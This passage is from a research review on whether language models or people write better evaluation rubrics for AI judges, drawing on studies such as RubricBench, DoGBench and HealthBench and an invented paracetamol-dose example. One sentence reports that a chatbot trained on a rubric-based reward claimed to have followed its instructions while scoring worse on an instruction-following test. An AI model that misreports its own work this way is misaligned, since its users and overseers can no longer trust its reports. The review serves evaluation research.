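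In both examples, the generated criteria cover how thoroughly the response carries out the request, but an evaluator needs to check first whether the request makes sense. Zhang and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples can't show how common it is. The safety results suggest that it isn't rare. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of the safety pairs with its own OpenRubrics-style criteria and on 91.3% with human criteria. When a user asked for fetishistic writing about a real celebrity, the generated criteria rewarded vivid detail and didn't mention refusal.

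### Did the models get a fair request?

The wording of Zhang and colleagues' prompt for criteria may partly explain this failure. The prompt, written in the style of OpenRubrics, describes the model as a specialist in instruction following and calls for a checklist to judge whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives". It is understandable that a model given this prompt along with "handle all the cases" would make full coverage a requirement. The human annotators evidently interpreted their job more broadly.

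The later paper *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 1,147 pairs with a different prompt, which told the model to work out the likely ways a response could fail before writing four to seven criteria. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the safety pairs was 50.0%, about twice its accuracy in the original study. The judging instructions also differed, and the safety subset is small (the published percentages imply about 80 pairs). Still, the size of the improvement suggests that the extremely poor safety scores in the original study came at least partly from its prompt for writing criteria.

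The overall gap barely changed. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Sun and colleagues measured 59.0% with the model's own criteria and 83.1% with the human ones. That gap of 24.1 points compares with 28.3 points for the same judge in the original study. Human criteria led in every area:

| Area | Own criteria | Human criteria | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 69.4% | 85.5% | 16.1 |
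| Science and mathematics | 64.4% | 83.6% | 19.2 |
| Chat | 54.7% | 80.6% | 25.9 |
| Programming | 59.0% | 86.4% | 27.4 |
| Safety | 48.8% | 92.5% | 43.7 |

The gap is smallest for instruction following, where the prompt states more of what matters, and largest for safety, where the most important requirement may be to refuse the prompt. This pattern fits the idea that models have the most trouble with requirements the user didn't state.

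Newer models haven't judged much better with their own criteria than with none. GPT-5.4 was right 61.1% of the time with no rubric and 60.3% with one it wrote itself. Across five other judges, Sun and colleagues found an average accuracy of 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with self-written ones, so the small benefit in the original study disappeared.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) also tested generated criteria on these pairs. The judge picked the preferred response 53.0% of the time with criteria from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 49% to 52% of the time with criteria from several smaller Qwen models. Safety was again the weakest area for most generators. The test included no human-written criteria, so it confirms only that generated criteria have low accuracy, not that human-written criteria do better. Tkachenko and colleagues tested more generators on RubricBench, but they ignored close scores, which removed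 38% to 54% of the comparisons, so their accuracies aren't comparable with these.

The repeat run by Sun and colleagues is good evidence that the gap wasn't caused by one team's prompts or software. It can't reveal problems in the benchmark itself, because it uses the same pairs, preference labels and human criteria. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 have since appeared, and they may write better criteria.

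### Does the choice of pairs exaggerate the gap?

Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead evaluators, and scores without a rubric were low. DeepSeek-v3.2 was right on only 38.8% of the pairs. If all its other verdicts were definite choices of the wrong response, reversing every verdict would have made it right on 61.2%, more than any of the seven judges in the original study achieved with its own criteria. A judge scores that low only if its tastes systematically favor the wrong answer. When the same model writes the criteria, it may put the same tastes into them.

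The scores below 50% aren't stable, however. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% in the original study and 56.1% in the repeat by Sun and colleagues, although the two prompts are nearly identical. The difference may come from details such as the order of the responses or how unreadable verdicts were handled. It is large enough to change whether generated criteria appear to help. Writing its own criteria raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 6.5 points in the original study and lowered it by 4.3 points in the repeat. The evidence on whether a generated rubric is better than none is therefore much weaker than the evidence that human criteria are better than generated ones.

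The possible gap is much smaller on ordinary pairs. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, three general collections of response pairs. The model averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own criteria. Perfect criteria could raise the 78.5% by at most 21.5 points, which is less than any of the seven gaps on RubricBench. The actual gap is unknown because these collections have no human criteria.

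Because these pairs were selected to be hard, an evaluator shouldn't expect human criteria to add 25 points on everyday requests. But the selection doesn't account for the result, since judges using human criteria saw the same misleading pairs and chose the right answer in most of them. A rubric is also most useful on hard pairs, because a judge can often get easy ones right without it.

### Are unmatched criteria really errors?

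A generated criterion can be useful even if the human annotators didn't think of it. No rubric is complete, but this measure treats the human one as if it were. In the deposit example, the model's question about collecting evidence counts as unmatched only because the solicitor left evidence out.

Zhang and colleagues' own data suggest that many unmatched criteria are reasonable. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary individual criteria were on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant irrelevant or invented. It gave a 1 to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones, with average ratings of 3.68 and 3.83. Claude Haiku 4.5 may rate other models' criteria too generously, but 17.9% is far enough below the unmatched rates of 54% to 76% to make "hallucination rate" a misleading name for them.

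The result also depends on what counts as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and expert criteria for 105 HealthBench conversations, combining recall and precision (the share of generated criteria with a match) into an F1 score. For the same rubrics, F1 was around 0.5 under a loose definition of similarity and as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other.

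Skalnes and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on comparing wording. They had a model edit a response just enough to pass one generated criterion it had failed, then checked whether it also passed more of the expert criteria. In 82% to 87% of cases, it passed no more of them. When the model instead edited a response to fail a generated criterion it had passed, 47% to 57% of the edits caused no expert criterion to fail. This second kind of edit changed about twice as many words as the first, so some of the expert criteria may have failed by accident. Much of what the generated criteria measured was separate from what the experts had asked for, even though the generators included Opus 5, a much newer model than any in RubricBench.

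A generated criterion that matches no human-written one isn't necessarily wrong, and the match rates don't show whether the humans or the model left out more. A useful baseline would be how well two human teams' rubrics match each other under the same strict rule. If they recovered only 60% of each other's criteria, a model's 50% would look fairly good. The gap in preference accuracy isn't open to this objection, because it doesn't depend on matching. Any valid extra criteria could have helped the judge choose correctly, but on these pairs the generated rubrics as a whole helped little.

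### Three people against one model call

The comparison also favors the human rubrics because much more effort went into them. Two annotators and a senior reviewer worked on each one, while the standard generated rubric took one inexpensive request. The result can't show that one person working quickly would do better than a model, or that a careful combination of several models would do worse than three people.

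The experiments with extra computation partly address this objection. If the model were making careless mistakes, more attempts or a round of revision should have fixed some of them, and neither did. But the same model may repeat a mistake in all 32 attempts, whereas a second person can bring different knowledge. The test with two random human criteria doesn't remove the advantage of review either, because those criteria had already been through the reviewer. A fairer test would compare a single annotator's rubric, before any review, with a model's rubric that a second model had criticized and a third had edited.

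Sun and colleagues argue instead that models write criteria for a good response in general, such as clarity and completeness, when the task is to separate two fairly good responses. This explains why so many generated criteria don't separate them. It doesn't explain the human advantage by itself, since the annotators also wrote from the instruction alone and still found criteria that separated the responses.

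However, when Sun and colleagues had a model write criteria from thousands of preference pairs and learned which ones to apply to each prompt, accuracy reached 82.8%, almost the same as with human criteria. Using just one learned criterion per prompt gave 81.5%. They take this to mean that a single decisive point often separates the responses. Alternatively, selecting pairs with misleading surface features may have created a pattern in the benchmark that the learned criteria picked up, such as the better response being the one that avoids unrequested extras.

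### What the human criteria got wrong

In Sun and colleagues' run, the judge with human criteria still chose the wrong response in 194 of the 1,147 pairs. With the learned criteria, it chose correctly in 152 of those. Some of the failures they examined involved poor human rubrics. For a story-writing prompt, the verdict depended on whether the response named a particular breakfast item, not on whether the story was coherent. For a short email reply, the human criteria favored a longer message that raised topics the user hadn't asked for.

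Both sets of criteria failed on the other 42 pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute 18 of these failures to personal taste and 19 to requirements that the judge couldn't check reliably. In the remaining five, the label was probably wrong. No rubric could reach 100% on this benchmark without reproducing these probable labeling mistakes.

Better preference accuracy also doesn't guarantee better criteria. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a rubric generator by rewarding criteria that led their judge to choose the preferred response. Preference accuracy rose, but the rubrics became less similar to expert-written ones. They also used several rubric-based scoring systems to train chatbots. Among the systems that compare responses side by side, the one with the highest preference accuracy produced a chatbot that claimed to have followed its instructions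 but scored lower on an instruction-following test than it had before training.

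## Do studies of other tasks and measures find the same gap?

Other studies only partly find the same gap, and their results depend heavily on how the model gets its criteria. In finance, a model asked directly for a rubric missed more than half of what the experts wanted. In software documentation, models that first researched the task missed less than a tenth. Most of these studies don't measure preference accuracy, so their figures can't be compared directly with RubricBench's gap of 22 to 28 points.

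### How often people and models write the same criteria

An early comparison, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), collected criteria from domain experts, lay users and language models for two subjects, nutrition and maths teaching. The experts' criteria went well beyond the prompt, especially when they wrote them before seeing any response. Nutrition specialists drew on dietary science and their knowledge of behaviour change, and repeatedly considered the imagined user's needs. This fits RubricBench, where models had the most trouble with requirements the user didn't state. But the finding is about the content of the criteria and doesn't establish that the experts' lists would produce better scores.

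Human-written and model-written checklists overlap more when the prompt states most of what matters. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's checklists with human-written ones for InFoBench, a test of how well models follow instructions. If the user asks for a letter of about 250 words, both checklists have an item about the length. Of 158 generated items, 104 had a human-written counterpart, which leaves 34% unmatched, compared with 54% to 76% on RubricBench.

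In InFoBench, the items that only GPT-4o or only people wrote show the opposite pattern from those in nutrition and maths teaching. GPT-4o's extra items often raised considerations that the question hadn't stated, while the people's extra items mostly checked the output's format. This may be because InFoBench tests whether models follow instructions, so the people who wrote its items had little reason to look beyond what the question stated.

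Overlap can also be high because human and model rubrics both use general criteria. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, a task description and asked for a generic rubric for a whole dataset. The models typically proposed five to eight qualities, each with a definition and a scale. Averaged across the models, 82% to 91% of the distinct criteria for chat and dialogue matched something in the dataset's human rubric. For summaries of news articles and biomedical papers, the figure was 49% to 73%. But the models proposed "relevance" 55 times and "coherence" 35 times across all the conditions, and it is easy to agree on criteria that broad.

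*DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write good software documentation, has the best result for model-written criteria. One maintainer of each software project commented on the documentation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the comments into a structured rubric. AI agents also researched each task and wrote their own rubrics, following writing principles that experts had reviewed. The maintainers and agents did not see each other's work. The agents' rubrics covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria.

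In the other direction, the maintainers' rubrics covered only 59.8% of the 361 generated criteria. When experts read the generated rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of. This suggests that many unmatched criteria are real requirements that the human authors missed, and RubricBench has no such direct evidence. The test is fairly lenient, though, because an expert may approve a sensible criterion without believing that it matters much. A model also worded both sets, which probably made matches easier to find.

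*DoGBench* also gives a reason not to rely on the maintainers alone. Each project had one maintainer, whose preferences were defensible but personal. Using those preferences as the standard would have changed what the benchmark measured.

### Whether the two kinds of rubric give the same scores

Two rubrics can cover the same topics and still score answers differently. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) tested this by scoring the same eight responses to each finance question with several generated rubrics and an expert one. It counted how many expert criteria each generated rubric matched, including the expected value, such as the correct profit margin.

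| Benchmark | Expert criteria matched by FinAutoRubric | Expert criteria matched by a direct request |
|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 60.8% | 32.5% |
| FrontierFinance | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 80.8% | 46.4% |

The simpler methods look much better if a criterion counts as a match whenever it is on the same topic as an expert's. By that standard, they covered 47% to 95% of the expert criteria, and two of them, Qworld and EvalAgent, covered more than FinAutoRubric on every benchmark. But Qworld's rankings of the responses were the furthest from the expert rubric's on every benchmark, so topic coverage is a poor guide to whether a rubric will score like an expert's. FinAutoRubric's rankings were the closest to the experts' on two benchmarks, and EvalAgent was ahead on FrontierFinance by a margin within the noise.

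The answer can change quickly, as it has for research reproduction, in which an AI agent tries to rebuild a published experiment from the paper. In April 2025, *PaperBench* reported that models such as OpenAI's o1 were excellent at summarizing papers but struggled to write a reliable rubric from start to finish, even after a lot of prompt engineering. Models' drafts were also hard to check because the rubrics were so complex.

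In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of generating such rubrics with two models. Giving the models additional support brought the scores from their rubrics much closer to those from the reference rubrics, and the best setting approached the human baseline. The wording of the criteria moved only modestly closer to the reference. This result, like the finance method that had good topic coverage but poor rankings, is a reason not to judge a rubric by its resemblance to another.

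Hong and colleagues also found that the generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, adapted poorly to a paper's field and tended to give high scores. This bias toward high scores does little harm if the aim is to rank agents, since it may raise all their scores, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to learn whether an agent reproduced 40% or 70% of a paper.

Like RubricBench's overlap measures, both studies treat the reference rubric as correct, so they can't show that a generated rubric is better.

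### Are models more consistent with their own criteria?

Siro and colleagues tested whether a model understands its own criteria best. Each model scored 50 outputs per dataset twice, once with the rubric alone and once with scored examples added. If the model understands a criterion well, the two sets of scores should agree. The table gives the average correlation across the five models.

| Dataset | Own criteria | Human-written criteria |
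|---|---|---|
| Chat responses (HelpSteer2) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Dialogue (USR) | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Biomedical summaries (SumPubMed) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

In these averages, the human-written criteria gave clearly steadier scores for dialogue, the models' own criteria did so for news summaries, and the two nearly tied on the other two datasets. These results don't support Siro and colleagues' conclusion that models interpret their own rubrics more effectively than human ones.

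They also gave one model's criteria to the others and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. With Llama's criteria, the models agreed well on dialogue (0.73 to 0.81) and hardly at all on biomedical summaries (−0.02 to 0.19). With GPT-4o's criteria, agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 on dialogue and from 0.00 to 0.19 on the summaries.

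Agreement also fell sharply with the human-written criteria, from 0.55–0.75 on dialogue to 0.10–0.31 on biomedical summaries, so who wrote the criteria explains little of the drop. The judges may not know enough biomedicine to apply any criterion about accuracy. Or the 50 summaries may have been too similar in quality to tell apart, which can make a reliability coefficient very low by itself, as Zhu showed in simulations.

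The models' agreement with people fell in the same way. When the models used human-written criteria, the Spearman correlation between their scores and human scores was 0.77 to 0.82 on dialogue, 0.31 to 0.65 on chat, 0.24 to 0.58 on news summaries and −0.09 to 0.30 on biomedical summaries. This is good evidence that rubric scores become unreliable on specialised factual text. However, Siro and colleagues give no matching figures for model-written criteria, so their study doesn't show which kind of criteria comes closer to human judgment on such text.

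### Is a model-written checklist better than none?

On RubricBench, criteria that judges wrote themselves helped slightly in one study and not at all in another. Furuhashi and colleagues found a clearer benefit with older and mostly smaller judges. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and gave them to eight judges, which compared 885 pairs of responses from LLMBar, a collection that includes pairs designed to mislead. Six of the eight judges were least accurate without a checklist. No one way of writing the checklists was best for every judge.

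They also tried using the checklist only when a judge gave inconsistent verdicts over ten repeats. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. When the judges scored single InFoBench responses from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48. An improvement would have been hard to detect on that task because the human scores were noisy, with a correlation between annotators of 0.353 on the easier half of the test and 0.519 on the harder half.

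Furuhashi and colleagues examined checklists that had moved a small judge's scores further from human scores. They removed one item at a time and counted it as harmful if the score from the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then moved closer to the human score. About 40% of the items were harmful by this test, though each usually had a small effect. The researchers read a sample of the harmful items and considered more than 85% of them usable.

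Harmful items were also more likely to resemble human-written ones. On InFoBench, 75 of the 102 harmful generated items had a human-written counterpart, compared with 29 of the 56 helpful ones. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that people rated responses inconsistently, using standards other than the ones they wrote down. Alternatively, the small judge may have misapplied good items. Either way, a criterion may not improve a score even if a person would also have written it.

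Training a model on criteria is another way to test whether they are useful. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for meeting a list of criteria. According to Scale AI's summary, the trained model scored 0.3194 on a set of HealthBench questions, against 0.2489 for a model rewarded with a single overall rating. Criteria also matched or beat rewards based on reference answers written by experts. But these comparisons change the form of the reward, so they don't show whether humans or models should write the criteria. RubricHub's training experiment changed only the rubrics, but models wrote both sets.

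### When the better text is an expert's

Most of the responses in these studies came from language models. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Meta, studied pairs in which an expert wrote one of the two texts. They took published computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A judge then compared each replacement with the original, seeing the pair in both orders.

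The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model, GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 designed the prompt for generating a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

The team's explanation is that its rubrics, before revision, tended to list the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A model does well on such a list by summarizing the whole paper in the introduction, while a skilled author deliberately leaves most of that out and loses points.

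The proposed remedy, expert-aligned rubrics, still has a model write the criteria but changes its instructions. A second model revises those instructions over several rounds, each time trying to make the expert's text score higher than the model-written text. The first trial used 52 sections, with eight papers for making revisions and five for checking them. On those five, the experts' sections began 4.2 points behind and moved ahead in the fourth round. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The revised criteria rewarded concise writing, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

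These rubrics predictably favour expert text, because the procedure selected them for doing so. They also separated good human writing from bad, which is better evidence that they work. Well-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on average, while poorly written ones outscored it by only 0.37, so the criteria probably measure more than superficial marks of human authorship. The approach may work better for some kinds of writing than others. On a scale where human writing counts as 10, training a model on such rubrics raised its score from 2.8 to 8.2 for stories, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia sections.

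Very few human judgments support any of this. When Meta published the work in September 2026, the researcher Jason Weston wrote that the team had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) counted 38 human judgments. In 18 of them, the researchers read sections for their own papers and preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. In the other 20, they read stories and preferred the trained model's by 19 to 1. Li, Jin and colleagues, who were themselves the judges in both studies, describe them as small and preliminary.

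All 38 judgments compare one model with another. Nobody read the expert's section beside the model's without knowing which was which, so the claim that the AI judges were wrong assumes that the published section is better. That is reasonable on average for carefully chosen papers, but it won't be true of every section. Some published introductions are dull, and the judge may have been right in some of those comparisons.

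### Where the studies conflict

| Study | Task | Source of the human standard | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | Misleading response pairs | Trained annotators, mostly in computing | Preference accuracy | Human criteria ahead by 22 to 28 points |
| *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* | Nutrition, maths teaching | Domain experts | Content of criteria | Experts go beyond the prompt |
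| *DoGBench* | Software documentation | Project maintainers | Overlap | Models cover 90.9% of human criteria |
| Furuhashi and colleagues | Following instructions | Human-written benchmark checklists | Overlap | 66% of generated items have a human match |
| *FinAutoRubric* | Finance | Finance experts | Overlap, ranking of responses | Models match 41% to 81% of criteria with their values |
| Hong and colleagues | Reproducing research | Reference rubrics | Similarity of scores | Best method approaches the human baseline |
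| Siro and colleagues | Dialogue, summaries | Generic dataset rubrics | Stability of scores | No clear winner |
| Li, Jin and colleagues | Sections of papers | Expert text, no human rubric | Which text scores higher | Standard generated rubrics always favour the model |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measure different outcomes, as the outcome column shows. A model's rubric can cover 90% of the human criteria and still choose the wrong response if the missing 10% includes the requirement that decides the comparison. The overlap figures also aren't comparable across studies, because each study defines a match differently. RubricBench used a strict rule, while Skalnes and colleagues describe a much looser one, under which two criteria match if the cosine similarity of their numerical representations is above 0.7. That rule could easily match a criterion about a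 30-day limit with one about a 90-day limit, since the sentences are nearly identical.

The gap also varies by task. Models come closest to people at writing rubrics when the prompt or the available documents state the requirements, as in following instructions or documenting software, and they do worse when the criteria need exact values or unstated knowledge. Some of this difference may come from preparation rather than the task, because the *DoGBench* agents did research before writing, while the standard RubricBench model answered one request.

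The gap between human-written and model-written rubrics isn't reliably larger when the human writers have more expertise. RubricBench's annotators were not specialists in most of the subjects they covered, yet their criteria were much better than the models'. The maintainers in *DoGBench* knew their own software well, but the models' criteria covered nearly everything they asked for.

Two conflicts remain. Furuhashi and colleagues found that checklists usually help a judge compare responses, while Sun and colleagues found no average benefit from self-written criteria on RubricBench. Both studies measured accuracy on response pairs. The most likely explanation is that newer judges already apply the criteria a checklist would supply. The source of the checklists may also matter, since GPT-4o wrote them for all the judges in the earlier study, and most of those judges were weaker models that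 could benefit from its help. The second conflict is over model-written criteria that match no human-written ones. RubricBench counts these as hallucinations, but *DoGBench* has better evidence because it had experts review them, and the experts often accepted them.

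## How do coarse criteria let plausible false answers pass?

A criterion such as "explains the treatment accurately" relies on the judge to know the facts about the treatment, so a plausible false answer can pass when the judge doesn't know them. A false statement can also go unpenalized because no criterion covers it. Experts and models both write rubrics with these faults.

### A wrong dose under two rubrics

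In this invented example, an adult in Britain with toothache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) they can take in a day. The chatbot recommends two 500 mg tablets every four hours, up to 12 tablets a day. The interval is correct, but an adult shouldn't take more than 8 tablets, or 4 g, in 24 hours. The rest of the answer is sound. It warns that cold remedies may also contain paracetamol and advises people with liver disease to ask a pharmacist first.

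| Generic criterion | Verdict | Specific criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | pass | Gives a single dose of one or two 500 mg tablets | pass |
| Explains the dose accurately | depends on the judge | Gives a limit of 8 tablets (4 g) in 24 hours | fail |
| Mentions relevant risks | pass | Requires at least four hours between doses | pass |
| Is complete | pass | Warns that cold remedies may contain paracetamol | pass |
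| Is clear | pass | Tells people with liver disease to seek advice first | pass |

To apply "explains the dose accurately", the judge must find the statements about the dose, recall the correct figures and compare the two. A judge that recalls the daily limit gives the answer 4/5, but one that doesn't gives it 5/5, the same score as a correct answer. The mistake is easy to miss because two tablets every four hours does come to 12 a day. The specific criterion includes the limit, so even a weak judge only has to notice that 12 tablets is more than the 8 allowed.

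The specific rubric reliably catches the error, but with equal weights the answer still scores 4/5, a high score for an answer that recommends an overdose. Raising the weight of the daily-limit criterion to 5 would lower the score to 4/9, or 0.44.

Suppose the answer also says that someone who has taken too much but feels well doesn't need medical help. This is dangerous because an overdose can damage the liver before it causes clear symptoms. None of the specific criteria covers this claim, so the score stays at 0.44. An alert judge might have objected to it under the generic criterion "mentions relevant risks". Coarse criteria apply to more kinds of error, but the judge has to notice the errors.

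### Missing criteria and vague criteria

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both faults with rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone. In one case, the response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the response gets full marks. In the other, the rubric has a criterion about defining convergence but doesn't include the correct definition, and a response that gets the concept wrong also gets full marks.

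A judge could easily accept a response that falsely defines mathematical convergence as taking smaller and smaller steps. In the running total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, the steps keep shrinking, but the total still grows without limit.

The rubric's writer could have prevented the second failure by spelling out the definition. The mistake about Asia is much harder to foresee, because a question about a capital gives little reason to add a criterion about its continent. *Rubric Armor* looks for such gaps by generating bad responses that pass the rubric.

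The writing guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) address only vague criteria. Like PRBench's rules, they require each criterion to contain the information needed to apply it, so they reject "Mentions the capital city of Canada" and recommend naming Ottawa.

### How much specific criteria help

*RubricRAG* compared four ways of scoring HealthBench answers: no rubric, five broad qualities such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared across many questions, and the criteria physicians wrote for each question. Physicians also wrote the good answers, while the bad ones came from a model told to follow criteria for unrelated questions. Several Qwen models, used as judges, preferred the good answer most often when they had the question-specific criteria. The coarser criteria produced many ties because both answers met them.

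The bad answers probably had much more wrong with them than a single false fact, which made this a fairly easy test. The coarse criteria still often failed to separate the answers. HealthBench's creators also supplied the broad qualities and shared criteria, so this weakness was in human-made rubrics.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used a harder test with 490 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a similar but false one. They compared a generic 12-criterion rubric they wrote themselves with two kinds of model-written rubric. OpenRubrics produced about 8 fairly general criteria per question, and RubricHub about 29 detailed ones. The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher on the 195 hardest pairs, with ties counted as half.

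| Judge | Generic, human-written | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.7% | 51.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 50.0% | 58.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.1% | 58.0% | 79.2% |

With the generic rubric, Qwen3-14B did worse than guessing. It scored the false answer higher in 46.7% of these pairs and the correct answer higher in only 26.2%. Farrow and colleagues attribute the false answers' high scores to their confident tone.

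A coarse rubric can work if the judge knows the subject. Across all 490 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 79.4% with the generic rubric and 82.6% with RubricHub's, a difference small enough to be chance. It scored only 66.9% with OpenRubrics, even though those criteria were written for the individual questions. This is probably because the generic rubric explicitly required medical accuracy, while the OpenRubrics generator had instructions to write "universal principles", which can leave even question-specific criteria too general to check.

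About 79% of RubricHub's criteria checked a particular fact. When Farrow and colleagues removed those criteria, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the hard pairs fell from 79.2% to 66.2%, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

However, RubricHub had an unusual advantage because Farrow and colleagues gave its rubric generator most of the medical research abstract that each question came from. A simple model that only checked whether each answer agreed with the abstract did about as well as the rubrics. The experiment is therefore good evidence for putting facts into criteria, but it doesn't show that a model could have found those facts by itself.

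### Errors that expert-written criteria miss

Farrow and colleagues also tested existing medical benchmarks by planting errors. They had OpenAI's o3 answer each question, then had another model insert exactly one clinical error into the answer without seeing the rubric. They scored both versions with the benchmark's own criteria.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the criteria | Original scored higher | Tie | Version with the error scored higher |
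|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | A language model, from reference answers | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Physicians wrote the criteria for both the most sensitive benchmark and the least sensitive one. Comparing the benchmarks can't show which authors write better criteria, because the questions and the number of criteria also differ. HealthBench Professional has about 2 criteria per question and HealthBench has about 11, so HealthBench Professional's criteria are less likely to cover an error in an answer.

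Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of their reviews, they thought the planted error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They all thought so for wrong doses, though they saw only nine examples. Yet across all the HealthBench pairs with a wrong dose, the two versions tied in 68.5% of cases, the original scored higher in 19.9%, and the version with the wrong dose scored higher in 11.6%. Some of those reversals are probably due to random variation in the judge's verdicts, in which case some of the higher scores for the original are too.

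HealthBench was much better at catching answers that told seriously ill people to wait, with the original answer scoring higher in 72.8% of those pairs. A physician can predict from the question that an answer might fail to recommend urgent care, but can't list every wrong number it might contain.

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers more heavily. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences or added irrelevant ones in answers to HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. Scores fell sharply as they reversed more sentences, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Adding irrelevant sentences had much less effect. The researchers often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter.

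Reversing a sentence's meaning often removes a statement that a criterion requires, but adding a sentence leaves every required statement in place. Added text can therefore go unpenalised whether it is merely irrelevant, which some evaluators may accept, or false. When Farrow and colleagues planted invented evidence, such as a fictional study, HealthBench scored the original higher in 18.8% of pairs and the altered version higher in 15.6%.

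*RubricRobustness* describes both benchmarks' criteria as "expert-curated". That fits HealthBench, but "curated" could also describe a list that a model drafted and people reviewed, so the steeper slope on WildBench isn't evidence in favor of either human-written or model-written criteria.

### A model can't write down a fact it doesn't have

A model that hasn't learned the daily limit for paracetamol can still write the criterion "gives the maximum daily dose", but an answer of 12 tablets appears to meet it, especially if the same model is the judge. If the model hasn't learned that overdoses can cause delayed liver damage, it probably won't write a criterion about seeking help.

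An expert with a gap in their knowledge would make the same mistakes, and a model may also leave out a fact it knows because nobody asked for it.

*RubricRAG* gives an example of what a model leaves out when it writes criteria from the question alone. A user in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' criteria cover arranging transport with the staff and, if the umbilical cord comes out early, raising the hips without pushing the cord back. The model's criteria are mostly sensible but general, such as clear steps for contacting emergency services, and don't mention the cord.

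The model also gave five of its ten criteria the wrong sign. For example, it gave −5 points to a criterion that begins "Avoids suggesting any home management", so a response would lose points for avoiding such suggestions. A response that met all ten criteria would score zero. The physicians' list is also flawed, since it awards 7 points for mentioning that light pressure may help in prolonged labour but deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

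Qwen3-14B wrote more specific rubrics when the researchers gave it physicians' rubrics for similar questions. They scored physician-written answers with the model's rubrics and compared the results with scores from the physicians' rubrics. The Spearman correlation was 0.43 with no examples, 0.47 with rubrics for random questions and 0.55 with rubrics for similar ones. Most of the gain therefore came from relevant examples, not from seeing what a rubric looks like. Qwen3-14B is a small model, and a stronger one would probably need less help.

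### Judging without a reference answer

A reference answer is a known good answer that the judge can compare with the response. A criterion that states the correct dose works like a small reference answer, while a coarse criterion leaves the judge without one. Research on judges with and without reference answers is therefore relevant, although most of it tests overall verdicts instead of rubrics.

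*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, July 2026) reported tests in three languages. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one changed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, though the typical change was smaller. On the subset that people checked, the changes generally agreed with human judgments.

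*No Free Labels* (2025) helps explain these generous scores. On difficult finance questions, judges without a reference answer agreed well with human experts only when the judges could answer the question correctly themselves. Reference answers written by experts largely fixed the problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that 12 judges' ratings on a general collection of prompts bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses looked good when the judge saw them alone.

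A judge without a reference can be too strict or too lenient. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus assessed answers about data on perovskite solar cells. Without a reference, it wrongly rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it couldn't verify the statistics. With a reference, its verdicts were right 99.4% of the time. When a judge lacks the facts, a plausible style probably pushes it toward leniency.

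### More criteria or more knowledge?

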